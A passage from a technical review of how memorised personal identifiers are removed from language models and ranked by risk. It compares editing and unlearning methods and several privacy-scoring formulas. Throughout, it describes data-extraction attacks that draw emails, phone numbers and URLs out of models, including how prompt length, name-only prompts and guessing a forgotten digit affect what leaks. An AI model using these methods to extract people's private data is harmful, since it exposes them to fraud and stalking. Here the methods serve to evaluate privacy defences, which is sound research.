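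Repetition in the training data increases memorisation, but developers can't estimate $p$ just by counting how often a value appears. Luo and colleagues cite recent work in which the redundancy of the information is a better explanation than frequency alone for which samples a model memorises. A phone number that appears 20 times in identical footers may be easier to recover than one that appears 20 times in unrelated passages.

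### Likelihood and harm

The identifiers that leak most often aren't necessarily the most harmful. When the attacker translates the passage, handles leak more often than emails or phone numbers, but they are probably the least harmful of the three because people choose them for public use. Whether emails or phone numbers leak more often depends on the sample and the attack, so no single ranking by likelihood holds across these experiments.

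None of these experiments measured natural leakage of the most harmful types of identifier. The cross-lingual study warns against applying its rates to government identifiers, financial data or health data. Social security numbers might leak less often than emails because they seldom appear on public web pages, or more often if the training data includes a leaked database containing thousands of them.

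In the cross-lingual study, with the original English passages, the most frequently leaked type of identifier leaks at most about twice as often as the least frequently leaked type in the same model. The differences are larger with translated prompts. The largest is for GPT-Neo 2.7B with German prompts, where handles leak about 53 times as often as phone numbers, although this ratio is based on a single leaked phone number. If one identifier does 100 times as much harm as another, it is still the greater risk even if the other leaks 53 times as often.

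A larger gap in leak rates could change the ranking. Suppose a handle has an 11% chance of leaking and does 1 unit of harm, while a passport number has a 0.1% chance and does 100 units. Their expected harms are 0.11 and 0.10, so the handle ranks slightly higher. A developer who assumed that passport numbers were as easy to extract as handles would overestimate their expected harm about a hundredfold. Developers therefore have reason to run extraction attacks on the identifiers in their own forget set before ranking them. Until they have done so, it makes sense to rank mainly by harm, because the evidence on harm is better than the evidence on likelihood.

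### What editing leaves behind

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared their editing method with MEMIT and with DeMem, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to paraphrase a memorised passage. They edited one type of identifier at a time and repeated the attack. With 200-token prompts, these numbers of identifiers still leaked:

| Model and type | Before | Ruzzetti and colleagues' method | MEMIT | DeMem |
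|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, emails | 179 | 0 | 1 | 88 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, phone numbers | 34 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, URLs | 75 | 16 | 11 | 56 |
| GPT-J, emails | 537 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-J, phone numbers | 161 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-J, URLs | 168 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

All three methods were least effective at removing URLs from the smaller model. In GPT-J, MEMIT did worst on URLs, DeMem on emails, and Ruzzetti and colleagues' own method on phone numbers. DeMem still removed at least 93% of every type. When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all three types together, their method left only one phone number and one URL.

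URLs may be harder to remove because the prompt often seems to contain most of the answer, since web pages link to other pages on the same site. The model can then copy the beginning of the URL from the prompt, even if the edit has removed everything the model stored. Ruzzetti and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems a more likely explanation than length. A URL is usually longer than a phone number, and one wrong character makes the attack fail, so its length should make it easier to remove.

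The number of identifiers that leak after an edit can depend on the length of the attacker's prompts. After MEMIT, GPT-J leaked 16 URLs with the 200-token prompts used for the edit and 39 with 50-token prompts. Before the edit, shorter prompts had extracted fewer URLs than longer ones. GPT-J leaked at most one email address after MEMIT with any prompt length. Testing only the original prompts would therefore underestimate the remaining leaks for URLs, but not for email addresses.

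### REVS

REVS is an editing method that makes the tokens of a private value unlikely without choosing a replacement. A feed-forward layer outputs a sum of the columns of its last matrix, each weighted by how strongly the current text activates it. Multiplying one column $n$ by the model's output matrix $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the column promotes it.

To remove a value, Ashuach and colleagues proceed as follows:

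1. They choose its two rarest tokens, because an attacker needs every token to reconstruct the value. For an email address, they ignore the domain.
2. They find the layers whose output ranks a chosen token highly.
3. In each of these layers, they take the columns that the prompt activates most strongly and select those that most promote the token.
4. They compute a column's scores $v = Un$, lower the token's score and convert the result back into a column, $n^* = U^{\dagger}v$. Here $U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.
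5. The conversion is inexact, so they repeat step 4 until the token ranks low enough. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 105,000th out of 128,256.

They edit further columns until the layer no longer ranks the token highly or they reach a limit on the number of edits.

Efficacy measures how far the chosen tokens have dropped in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. A value gets the full score once at least one of its two tokens is outside the top 100. Specificity is the share of untargeted identifiers of the same type that the model can still reproduce. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity, and for social security numbers it also includes efficacy on sentences not used for the edit.

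| Model and type | Unlearning score | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 89.6 | 98.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, emails | 62.4 | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, URLs | 44.3 | 78.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | 81.5 | 99.95 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, emails | 80.7 | 97.2 | 69.0 |

On Llama-3-8B, REVS hid the URLs better than the emails, but URLs have the lowest overall score because the edits also destroyed more than two thirds of the URLs that the researchers meant to keep. Those URLs were also memorised, so losing them may do no harm in itself, but the loss shows that the edits affected much more than their targets.

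The models learned these identifiers in different ways, so the scores don't establish that the most dangerous ones are the easiest to forget, though that would be convenient for risk-weighted forgetting. The emails and URLs were real values that the model had memorised during its original training. The social security numbers were 40 fictional ones, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote five sentences around each. Ashuach and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on these 200 sentences for four passes, so each model was trained on every number 20 times shortly before the attempt to remove it.

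A model may store a real social security number from an old web page quite differently. The settings also favoured social security numbers and emails over URLs, because the researchers tuned REVS separately for each of the first two but reused the email settings for URLs.

The other six methods are stronger evidence against an advantage for social security numbers, because on Llama-3-8B all six scored lower on social security numbers than on emails. For example, a version of negative preference optimisation that also penalises changes to the model's other outputs scored 12.0 on social security numbers and 32.8 on emails. On GPT-J, the gap nearly disappears even for REVS. The only order that holds for all seven methods on Llama-3-8B is emails above URLs.

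Removing numbers may also weaken a model's arithmetic. After REVS removed the social security numbers from Llama-3-8B, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.8 to 44.2. Removing email addresses lowered the score by only half a point. Ashuach and colleagues think the larger drop is probably due to the numerical targets and the strength of the edit. The model uses the same digits for arithmetic, so developers should test its mathematical ability before assuming that social security numbers can be removed with little harm.

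Full efficacy is also less reassuring for digits than for words. A token that stands for three digits has only 1,000 possible values, so an attacker who can test guesses may not be slowed much when the right one drops out of the top 100.

### Proactive Privacy Amnesia

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, go further and make the model forget a single token of each value. They look for the token that does most to make the rest predictable. Let $H_k$ be the model's loss on the $k$-th token of the value, which is high when the model finds that token surprising. They define the memorisation factor as

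$$D_k = \frac{H_k - H_{k+1}}{H_k}.$$

The factor is close to 1 when the $k$-th token is hard to predict and the next one is easy. For example, losses of 4 and 1 on two successive tokens give a factor of 0.75. In one phone number, the first digit after the area code had the highest factor.

They apply gradient ascent to that token alone, then train the model to give an invented value for the same person, which repairs some of the damage to its general performance. They tested the method on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B after fine-tuning them on Enron emails and a collection of fraud emails. The attacks included rephrased questions, prompts with the person's name, and soft prompts, which are artificial inputs that the attacker trains to draw out private data.

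The method reduced the risk score for phone numbers by 100%, but the reduction for physical addresses ranged from 9.8% to 87.6%. Some of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. For phone numbers, Kuo and colleagues count how many digits would have to change to turn the model's answer into the real number. For addresses, they look up the predicted location and compare its details with those of the real one, so a made-up address can earn partial credit for being in the right area.

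The structure of an address probably matters too. In one of their examples, the token with the highest memorisation factor is the beginning of the word "Suite", which comes after the street number and street name. Forgetting it could stop the model from giving the right office but still let it give the right building, which is the dangerous part for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The memorisation factor selects the token that most helps the model's prediction, which can differ from the token that does the most harm.

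A phone number has no such independent parts, so if the model forgets one digit, it can get all the later ones wrong. But an attacker can try all ten possibilities for the missing digit. If the attacker supplies the right one, a high memorisation factor means that the next token was easy to predict, at least before the model forgot anything. The method's success with phone numbers may therefore depend on attackers asking for the whole number at once.

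Kuo and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on phone numbers could also work on social security and credit card numbers, since all three consist of digits. This is plausible, but it would be risky to assume that the defence would also work on all three, because the models learned the phone numbers through fine-tuning, just as the models in the REVS experiment learned social security numbers.

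### What can remain about a person

Even when a model has forgotten a value, it may still produce the part that the value shares with others, such as an email address's domain. Ashuach and colleagues show a model's outputs for ten randomly chosen email addresses after applying REVS. For three of them, the model gave a different username at the correct domain. One domain was Gmail, which reveals little, but the other two belonged to a university and a publisher, so the outputs still revealed where those people probably worked.

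This follows from the design of REVS, which does not remove domains. Many people share a domain, just as many share a diagnosis, so forgetting a domain would make the model less useful. Shared information is therefore likely to remain after unique information is removed, regardless of which is more harmful.

The model may also still be able to identify the owner of a value. The attacks in these removal experiments all start from a passage or a name and ask for the value. Someone who finds an unfamiliar phone number on a partner's bill has the opposite question, and it can be just as dangerous to the person at the other end. A successful defence against the first kind of question doesn't imply a defence against the second, as Bayes' rule shows:

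$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{value}) = \frac{P(\text{value} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{P(\text{value})}.$$

If the value belongs to only one person, the denominator equals the numerator. Forgetting makes both smaller by the same factor, and the probability of the right name stays at 1. A real language model may not obey Bayes' rule across different prompts, so it might do better or worse than this. The developer has to test the reverse question separately.

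Reducing one kind of leak can increase another. When Ruzzetti and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with the original passages, DeMem cut the number of email addresses the model leaked from 179 to 88. But one of their name-only prompts, which had extracted no addresses before, then extracted nine. The increase is small, but an attacker who knew only those nine people's names could now reach them more easily.

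## Turning risk into a score

A developer with thousands of identifiers to remove can't weigh the harm, permanence and identifiability of each one by hand, so Jeon and colleagues propose a formula. It gives a PII risk index (PRI) between 0 and 1 for a single identifier or for several that leak together. They published many of the inputs along with the results, so anyone can check whether the formula works as they intended.

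### The PII risk index

Jeon and colleagues score each attribute from 0 to 1 on seven factors. These are identifiability, sensitivity, usability to attackers, linkability, permanence, exposability (how often or widely people expose the attribute in normal use) and compliancy (how severe the legal consequences of a breach would be). The factors are based on guidance by NIST and DHS and on HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An organisation can change the scores to suit its own policies.

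Suppose that $l$ attributes leak together. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score of attribute $i$ on factor $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that the organisation gives to that factor. With $k$ factors, the index is

$$\text{PRI} = \tanh(r), \qquad r = kl\lambda + \sum_{i} \prod_{j} a_{ij}\, w_{ij},$$

where the sum runs over the leaked attributes and the product over the factors. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers nearly unchanged and flattens large ones so that the result never reaches 1. Jeon and colleagues set $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 0.025$, so the first term adds 0.175 for every leaked attribute, whatever it is. They include this count term because a product of fractions shrinks with every extra factor, which would make the risk look smaller.

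### Recomputing the published scores

The paper's text doesn't match its equation. The text describes an inner product, where each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added, with weights that sum to 1, but the equation multiplies everything together. The product of seven weights that sum to 1 is at most about 0.0000012, reached when each weight is 1/7. The second term would then nearly vanish, and every single attribute from gender to passport number would score $\tanh(0.175) = 0.173$.

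The published scores fit a third version, in which the product of the seven scores is multiplied by a constant of about 0.49:

$$r = 0.175\,l + 0.49 \sum_{i=1}^{l} \prod_{j=1}^{7} a_{ij}.$$

The paper doesn't include the products and recalculated scores in this table, which were worked out for this reference. For combinations, the second column gives the sum of the attributes' products.

| Attributes | Product of the seven scores | Published PRI | Recalculated PRI |
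|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0004 | 0.173 | 0.1734 |
| Region | 0.0047 | 0.175 | 0.1755 |
| ZIP code | 0.0138 | 0.179 | 0.1798 |
| Date of birth | 0.0134 | 0.179 | 0.1796 |
| Name | 0.0227 | 0.183 | 0.1840 |
| Detailed address | 0.1089 | 0.224 | 0.2245 |
| Phone number | 0.5184 | 0.404 | 0.4045 |
| Driver's licence number | 0.6480 | 0.456 | 0.4562 |
| Social security or passport number | 0.8000 | 0.513 | 0.5132 |
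| Name, region | 0.0273 | 0.349 | 0.3482 |
| Name, detailed address | 0.1315 | 0.392 | 0.3923 |
| Region, gender, date of birth | 0.0185 | 0.488 | 0.4885 |
| Gender, ZIP code, date of birth | 0.0277 | 0.491 | 0.4919 |

If Jeon and colleagues cut off their scores after the third decimal instead of rounding them, every row matches except name with region, which is off by 0.001. A constant of 0.49 could come from seven weights of about 0.9, or from two weights of 0.7 and five of 1. Both sets add up to more than 6.

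Three published combinations pair a name with medical records (0.544), a credit card number (0.567) or a bank account number (0.665). Readers cannot check these scores because the paper gives no factor scores for the second item in each pair. With the same constant, the bank account number would need a product of 0.90 to reach 0.665, higher than the social security number's 0.80.

The discrepancy matters to anyone using the index. An organisation that followed the text, with equal weights, would score gender at 0.476, a social security number at 0.817, and a name with a region at 0.906, so it would work harder to forget someone's name and region than their social security number. An organisation that followed the equation, with weights adding up to 1, couldn't tell single identifiers apart.

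### The effect of counting attributes

Nearly all of gender's score comes from the count term. Before that term and the tanh are applied, a social security number has about 2,000 times the risk of a gender, and afterwards it has three times the risk. Method B from the earlier example, which leaves ten genders in the model, still scores as safer than method A, which leaves five social security numbers. But the totals are 1.7 for B and 2.6 for A, a much smaller gap than most people would expect.

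The count term has more influence on combinations. Any three attributes score at least 0.48, however harmless they are. Gender, date of birth and ZIP code score 0.491, and replacing the ZIP code with the region only lowers this to 0.488. Yet Sweeney and Golle both found that far fewer people are unique when a larger area replaces the ZIP code. Jeon and colleagues cite Sweeney's 87% as a reason to score combinations, but their index gives little weight to the geographic detail that makes this combination identifying.

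Any four attributes together score at least 0.604, while a single attribute scores at most 0.582, even with the maximum on every factor. Gender, region, ZIP code and date of birth together will therefore always outrank a DNA profile. They also outrank a name with medical records. Adding the region to a ZIP code raises the score from 0.179 to 0.344, even though the ZIP code already reveals the region.

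A more basic problem is that the index can't represent the extra risk of an association. The PRI formula adds the values of $r$ and then applies tanh, which shrinks the total. A combination therefore always scores less than the sum of its parts, whereas a name with a diagnosis should score more. For gender, ZIP code and date of birth, the separate scores add up to 0.531, but the combined score is 0.491.

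Changing $\lambda$ would help with some of this. Halving it to 0.0125, as Jeon and colleagues did in one further experiment, lowers the score for gender to 0.087 and for a social security number to 0.446, which raises the ratio between them from 3 to about 5. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help with redundancy or associations, because each attribute still adds its own fixed amount.

### The effect of multiplying factors

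Jeon and colleagues say that an organisation can disregard a factor, such as usability, by giving it zero weight. But the factors are multiplied together, so a single zero weight makes the whole product zero. An organisation that disregarded usability this way would also remove sensitivity, permanence and every other factor from the calculation, and a social security number would score 0.173, the same as gender.

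Weights other than zero don't work as intended either. If an organisation uses the same weights for every attribute, they can be moved to the front:

$$\prod_j w_j a_j = \Big(\prod_j w_j\Big)\Big(\prod_j a_j\Big).$$

When weighted scores are multiplied together, doubling the weight of sensitivity has the same effect as doubling the weight of linkability. An organisation that wants to keep the product should instead use the weights as exponents, $\prod_j a_j^{w_j}$. A score with an exponent of zero becomes 1 and no longer affects the result, while a larger exponent makes differences in that factor count for more.

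Multiplication also exaggerates differences between attributes when several factors measure nearly the same thing. In the example scores, sensitivity, usability and identifiability rise and fall together, so multiplying them is a bit like counting one property three times. An attribute with 0.9 on all seven factors has a product of 0.48, one with 0.8 has 0.21, and one with 0.5 has less than 0.01, so a difference of 0.1 in how someone judges each factor can more than double the result.

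The order of the ten single attributes is more robust than the distances between them. Ranking them by the average of their seven scores gives the same order as ranking them by the product. A developer could therefore use the index for single identifiers with some confidence to decide which requests to process first, but multiplying a training loss by the index also requires the distances to be right.

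### Multiplying harm by ease of identification

Privacy regulators have a simpler formula for a related problem. When a company loses personal data, it has to judge how serious the breach is and whether to notify the people affected. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), which the EU's network security agency wrote with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities, calculates

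$$\text{severity} = \text{context} \times \text{ease of identification} + \text{circumstances}.$$

The law firm DLA Piper used it as the starting point for a tool that helps companies to assess breaches.

The context score starts at 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health. The assessor then raises or lowers it depending on the circumstances. A list of names and phone numbers gets 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 if it comes from a luxury car dealer, 3 if it comes from an online pharmacy for diabetics, and 4 if it names undercover police. Card details get 4 if they are complete enough for fraud, but 1 if they are more than ten years old and the cards have expired. A password gets the score of whatever it unlocks, from 1 for a music store to 4 for a bank account.

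Ease of identification is scored 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Among the circumstances, loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability can each add up to half a point, and malicious intent adds another half point. A total below 2 is low severity, meaning a few inconveniences. Scores from 2 to 3 are medium. Scores from 3 to 4 are high, with consequences such as stolen funds or a lost job. At 4 or above, the severity is very high and the consequences may be irreversible.

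Multiplication lets a combination of data score higher than the sum of its parts, which the PRI can't do. A diagnosis that nobody can trace to a patient scores 4 × 0.25 = 1, and a fairly rare name alone scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Together they score 4 × 0.5 = 2, rather than 1.5. Adding the patient's date of birth and email address makes identification certain and raises the score to 4. A leak from a public chatbot would add another half point, because ENISA adds that much when an unknown number of people can see the data.

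ENISA also scores the same identifier differently depending on the situation. A social security number gets 0.25 for identification if an attacker has nowhere to look it up, 0.75 if it reveals a birth date and comes with a postal address, and 1 if it comes with the person's name. If the context score is 4 because the number enables fraud, the severity ranges from 1.5 to 4.5, including the half point for confidentiality. The low figure is probably too optimistic for American numbers, many of which criminals can already look up in leaked databases.

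The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, replaced the multiplication with addition. Its *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023), which staff use for breaches of the ICO's own data, gives 0 to 2 points each for context, identification and circumstances. Addition is easier to calculate, but the effect of identification no longer depends on how sensitive the data is. Making an untraceable record easy to trace adds 2 points whether the record contains a diagnosis or a job title. In ENISA's formula, the same change adds 3 points for the diagnosis and 0.75 for the job title.

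ENISA warns that its scores aren't meant as a general ranking of types of data, so a developer who borrows its formula for unlearning should score individual items in their context. The scores also have a narrow range. The highest possible score is 16 times the lowest without the points for the circumstances of the breach, and only six times the lowest with the half point for loss of confidentiality. Exposing an undercover officer's phone number could get the officer killed, but its context score is only four times that of a supermarket customer's number.

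### A linear index that sets training noise

*SA-ADP* (Etuk and Matrawy, 2025) uses a score during training, before any leak can happen. It builds on a form of differential privacy that limits the size of each training update and then adds random noise to it, which makes it harder for the model to memorise any one example. The standard method adds the same amount of noise everywhere, whereas SA-ADP adds more to tokens in sensitive identifiers, less to those in other identifiers, and none to ordinary text.

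Its index for a type of identifier is

$$S = 0.4\,(1 - f) + 0.3\,L + 0.3\,D,$$

where $f$ is the type's share of all identifiers in the dataset. $L$ is 1 if a language model says that the type is linkable, and $D$ is 1 if it says that privacy laws protect the type. Otherwise they are 0. A score from 0.51 to 1 leads to a noise level of 3.0, and a score from 0.01 to 0.50 to a level of 2.0.

Because the index is a sum, an organisation can set a weight to zero and lose only that factor. However, the later steps discard most of the information. If the language model never answers "yes" for a type of identifier, that type scores at most 0.4 and gets the low noise level. Two "yes" answers give it a score of at least 0.6 and the high noise level. One "yes" also gives it the high level, unless the type makes up more than 47.5% of the identifiers in the dataset. The noise therefore depends almost entirely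 on whether the model answered "yes" at least once. Since the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, a model could reasonably answer "yes" for gender, which would then get as much noise as a social security number.

The rarity term can also move a score in the wrong direction. In a hospital's dataset, diagnoses might be the most common type of personal information, and the index would lower their score for that reason. A type that appears rarely in a dataset isn't necessarily identifying or harmful, even though rare values do identify people better.

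Etuk and Matrawy tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on four datasets. Noise affected ordinary language most on Wikitext-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Accuracy there was 62.6% without noise, 61.0% with SA-ADP, 38.1% with uniform noise at a level of 2.0, and 25.0% at 3.0. On two datasets of customer service conversations, all the methods had nearly the same accuracy.

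The improvement on Wikitext-2 may have little to do with the sensitivity scores. SA-ADP adds no noise for ordinary words, while the standard method adds noise to all updates, so SA-ADP would probably preserve more accuracy even if it treated every identifier the same. Etuk and Matrawy don't compare it with a method that adds uniform noise to identifiers only, which would be a fairer test. They also don't report any tests with extraction attacks. Their privacy budgets, which measure the strength of the mathematical guarantee, look better than the standard method's, but an identifier that the detection step misses gets no noise and so no protection.

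### Letting one severe attribute outrank the rest

Under the PRI, enough mild attributes outrank a severe one. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, rule this out. Their framework scores the privacy risk of photographs, but its levels also suit text:

- Level 1 covers attributes that identify one person on their own, such as a recognisable face, a fingerprint or a passport number.
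- Level 2 covers attributes that refer to a person or reveal something sensitive, such as a full name, a diagnosis or a political affiliation.
- Level 3 covers attributes that help to identify or profile someone in combination, such as age, gender, occupation and city.
- Level 4 covers mostly harmless context, such as the interior of a home.

An attribute gets 330 points at level 1, 30 at level 2, 5 at level 3 and 1 at level 4. The framework has 3 attributes at level 1, 10 at level 2, 5 at level 3 and 4 at level 4. All the attributes below level 1 add up to 10 × 30 + 5 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 329 points, so a single level 1 attribute always outweighs them. Likewise, a single attribute at level 2 or 3 outweighs all the attributes below its level combined. Tsaprazlis and colleagues then convert the points to a scale from 0 to 1 on which each level has its own range. Level 1 starts at 0.711, level 2 at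 0.514 and level 3 at 0.292.

This rule prevents many minor details from outranking a passport number, but it also prevents harmless details from being scored as high-risk when combined. A full name alone scores 0.514, even if thousands of people share it. A photograph that reveals someone's age, gender, city, activities and lifestyle scores lower, even if only one person in the world fits that description. Tsaprazlis and colleagues start from the observation that harmless attributes can combine to identify people, but their scoring rule lets such combinations affect the order only within a level.

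The framework also gives combinations at the same level the same score. Under its formula, a name with a diagnosis and a name with an email address both score about 0.576. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that attributes within a level may differ in how well they identify people and that some combinations may be much riskier than others.

A strict order suits a queue of deletion requests, where a developer may well want to process every passport number before any job title. It works less well when the forgetting budget is limited, because it gives the developer no reason to move on from a level 1 item that is already almost impossible to extract to a hundred level 2 items that anyone can extract.

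### Asking a language model for the inputs

The formula's scores can be no more reliable than its inputs, which Jeon and colleagues took from GPT-4o. They assumed that the model's understanding of language reflects how people see these risks. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias, and they recommend that privacy officers and lawyers review the index before anyone uses it on real data.

The closest test of that assumption is in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* by Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025). They asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate 250 texts, including emails, reviews and posts about mental health, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

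People disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.39 across all participants and an average of 0.54 between pairs. The larger models agreed much better with the average human rating than with individuals. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) found the same on these 250 texts with a newer model, Mistral Large 3, in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*. The model's alpha was 0.72 with the average rating and 0.50 with individuals, so it predicted one person's view about as well as another person would.

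GPT-4o gave the texts an average score of 2.2, slightly below the human average of 2.4, whereas the 13 models as a group tended to overestimate, with an average of 2.6. The gap between GPT-4o and people was larger for tweets, which GPT-4o scored 1.0 and people scored 1.6. For posts on a mental health forum, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than people, at 3.4 compared with 3.2. A second OpenAI model would be a poor check on these scores, because the company's three models agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.98.

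These results give some support to using a model to set default scores, but they don't validate the numbers in Jeon and colleagues' table. The participants rated whole texts and weren't asked how permanent a phone number is or how useful a passport number would be to a criminal. They also judged privacy by different criteria. Some looked for names and locations, some went by the topic, and one chose "harmless" whenever the writer was unidentifiable. Even perfect agreement with public opinion wouldn't show that a score predicts harm, since most people know little about how fraud works.

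More recent models have similar trouble with intermediate risks. Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked eight models to score photographs without explaining the framework. GPT-5.2's scores were 0.20 too low on average, and Gemini 3 Flash's were 0.17 too low. When the researchers explained the four levels, GPT-5.2's scores were only 0.05 too low and Gemini 3 Flash's were 0.01 too high. This is good evidence that a capable model can apply a scheme it is given, but little evidence about whether the scheme is right, because the "correct" scores came from the framework's own formula.

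Loiseau and colleagues used model ratings to measure how much redacting a document improves privacy. They trained a small model on Mistral's ratings and applied it to 555 court documents, in which experts had marked direct identifiers such as names and indirect ones such as age and profession. The average score fell from 3.25 for the original documents to 2.91 with only the direct identifiers removed, 3.02 with only the indirect ones removed and 1.39 with both removed.

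Removing both kinds of identifier lowered the score by 1.86, while removing only the direct ones lowered it by 0.34 and removing only the indirect ones lowered it by 0.23. Either kind is nearly enough on its own to make the text seem private. Adding the direct identifiers back to the fully redacted text raises the score by 1.63, adding the indirect ones raises it by 1.52, and adding both raises it by only 1.86. This explanation fits the figures better than Loiseau and colleagues' view that the two kinds increase each other's risk. A developer who removes only the names would therefore achieve little by this measure.

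One of Loiseau and colleagues' checks also gives reason for caution, because blacking out 30% of the words at random raised the score to 3.56. They explain that this made the text less coherent but left identifying details in place. But removing information can't make a document more revealing, so at least part of the score must depend on something other than risk.

Developers can sometimes measure an input instead of asking for an opinion. GPT-4o rated the identifiability of gender at 0.3, date of birth at 0.4 and ZIP code at 0.5. Cook gives figures for how much information each contains. Divided by the 28.3 bits needed to single out one US resident, they come to 0.04 for gender, 0.53 for date of birth and 0.49 for ZIP code. GPT-4o therefore rated gender much too high relative to the other two, and wrongly ranked ZIP code above date of birth.

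### Learning from identity theft cases

Risk scores can also be based on records of past crimes instead of a model's opinion. Niu and Barber (2025), in *Privacy Risk Predictions Based on Fundamental Understanding of Personal Data*, used 5,636 cases of identity theft and fraud that the University of Texas had collected. For each case, they listed the information the criminals started with and what they obtained or exposed as a result. They drew a network of 1,733 types of information, with an arrow from one type to another whenever the first had led to the second.

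The number of cases behind an arrow gives an estimate of linkability. In the paper's illustration, a leaked name led to a bank account in three cases and to a birth date in seven, which gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. These are shares of the recorded consequences. The true probability that a leaked name leads to a bank account must be far lower, because the data leaves out the many times a name became known and nothing happened.

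To estimate the monetary value of a type of information, they divide the loss in each case equally among the types involved and add up the shares:

$$\text{value}(A) = \sum_{\text{cases with } A} \frac{\text{loss in the case}}{\text{number of types in the case}}.$$

This total grows with the number of cases, so it combines how much a type is worth with how often it appears. Suppose names appear in 1,000 cases with losses of \$10,000 each, passport numbers appear in 10 cases with losses of \$100,000 each, and every case involves five types. Names get a value of \$2 million and passport numbers \$200,000, although the average loss is ten times as high when a passport number is involved. Dividing by the number of cases would fix this, but splitting each loss equally would still credit a name with as much of the loss as the account number the thief needed.

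*Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025), which draws on the same collection of cases, gives each type of identifier two scores. Both come from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks an item in a network highly if other highly ranked items point to it. The first score gives more weight to arrows that appear in more cases, and the second to arrows whose cases have larger total losses. Total losses also grow with the number of cases, so the second score still mixes frequency with loss. A developer would have to check which way the arrows run. If they point from the leaked information to what it led to, as in Niu and Barber's network, PageRank tends to give higher scores to the information thieves end up with than to the information they start with, which is what the developer needs to find.

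Crime data also covers only some kinds of harm. An outed employee or a stalking victim who has to move house may never appear in a fraud case. A developer could use crime data to estimate financial harm and the official gradings to estimate other kinds, as long as it converts both to the same scale.

### What a usable score needs

The most important requirement is to separate the likelihood of a leak from its severity. Companies should already assess both under European guidance on data breaches, according to a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The PRI combines them by including exposability among its seven factors. GPT-4o also gave a social security number an exposability of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a name and 0.4 for gender, although people reveal their names and genders far more often. ENISA's formula also mixes likelihood with severity, though to a lesser extent, by adding half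 a point for malicious intent partly because it makes misuse more likely.

Severity depends on the person and the information, so it stays the same when a developer retrains or edits the model. The likelihood of extraction differs between models and should fall as forgetting proceeds. If the developer scores the two separately, they can run an extraction attack after each round of forgetting and update only the likelihood. With a combined score, they would have to reassess severity as well, or the score would be out of date.

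Severity should in turn be the product of the harm and the chance of identifying the owner. Let $p_i$ be the probability that someone extracts item $i$, $q_i$ the probability that they can then tell whom it belongs to, and $H_i$ the harm if they can. The expected harm is

$$p_i \, q_i \, H_i.$$

The harm if someone extracts the item, written $h_i$ earlier, is $q_i H_i$. If exposing a diagnosis does 50 units of harm, $h_i$ is 50 when the name next to it is unique and about 4 when 12 people share the name and nothing else distinguishes them. For a combination of details, the developer should estimate $q_i$ from the number of people who fit all of them. Adding a region to a ZIP code then leaves $q_i$ unchanged, while adding a birthday raises it a lot if only one person still fits.

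If a developer multiplies a training loss by the score, a score of 0.8 should mean twice the harm of 0.4. ENISA's levels and the visual framework don't have this property, and neither does the PRI, because of its count term and tanh. The property isn't necessary if a developer only needs to decide the order in which to process requests.

An organisation should also be able to check how much the ranking depends on uncertain inputs. It could recompute the ranking after changing each input by a plausible amount, for example by using the highest and lowest ratings from several models and a few experts. If a passport number always ranks above a job title, the exact figures hardly matter. If a phone number and a home address keep changing order, the developer should treat them as equally urgent or find out more about the people they belong to.

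## Turning a score into a forgetting priority

Once every identifier has a score, the developer has to decide how to use it. They can multiply each identifier's training loss by its score, so that riskier identifiers have more effect on the model's updates. They can use the scores to decide which deletion requests to process first, or require riskier identifiers to withstand more attacks before they count as forgotten. They can also limit how much usefulness the model may lose in total and use the scores to divide that allowance among the identifiers.

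Jeon and colleagues multiply each item's loss by a weight. This is the easiest option to add to existing methods, but it gives the developer the least control over the outcome, because the weight sets how strongly training pushes the model to forget an item, not how well the model forgets it.

### Putting requests in order

The PRI is adequate for ordering requests, at least for single attributes, because ordering requires only a ranking. If all requests take equally long, the developer should start with the most harmful item. Otherwise, it should start with the item whose removal avoids the most harm per day of work. Suppose one item causes 100 units of expected harm each day it stays in the model and takes five days to remove, while another causes 40 units a day and takes one day. Starting with the more harmful item results in 5 × 100 + 6 × 40 = 740 units of expected harm, while starting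 with the quicker one results in 1 × 40 + 6 × 100 = 640.

The order doesn't determine how thoroughly the model forgets each item, so the developer needs a separate rule for that. They also have to retest earlier items from time to time, because every new batch changes the same weights.

### Setting a standard for each attribute

Let $C(\theta)$ be the usefulness that the model loses, $\tau$ the highest extraction probability that the law tolerates, and $\varepsilon$ the most expected harm that the developer will accept from any one item. The problem is then

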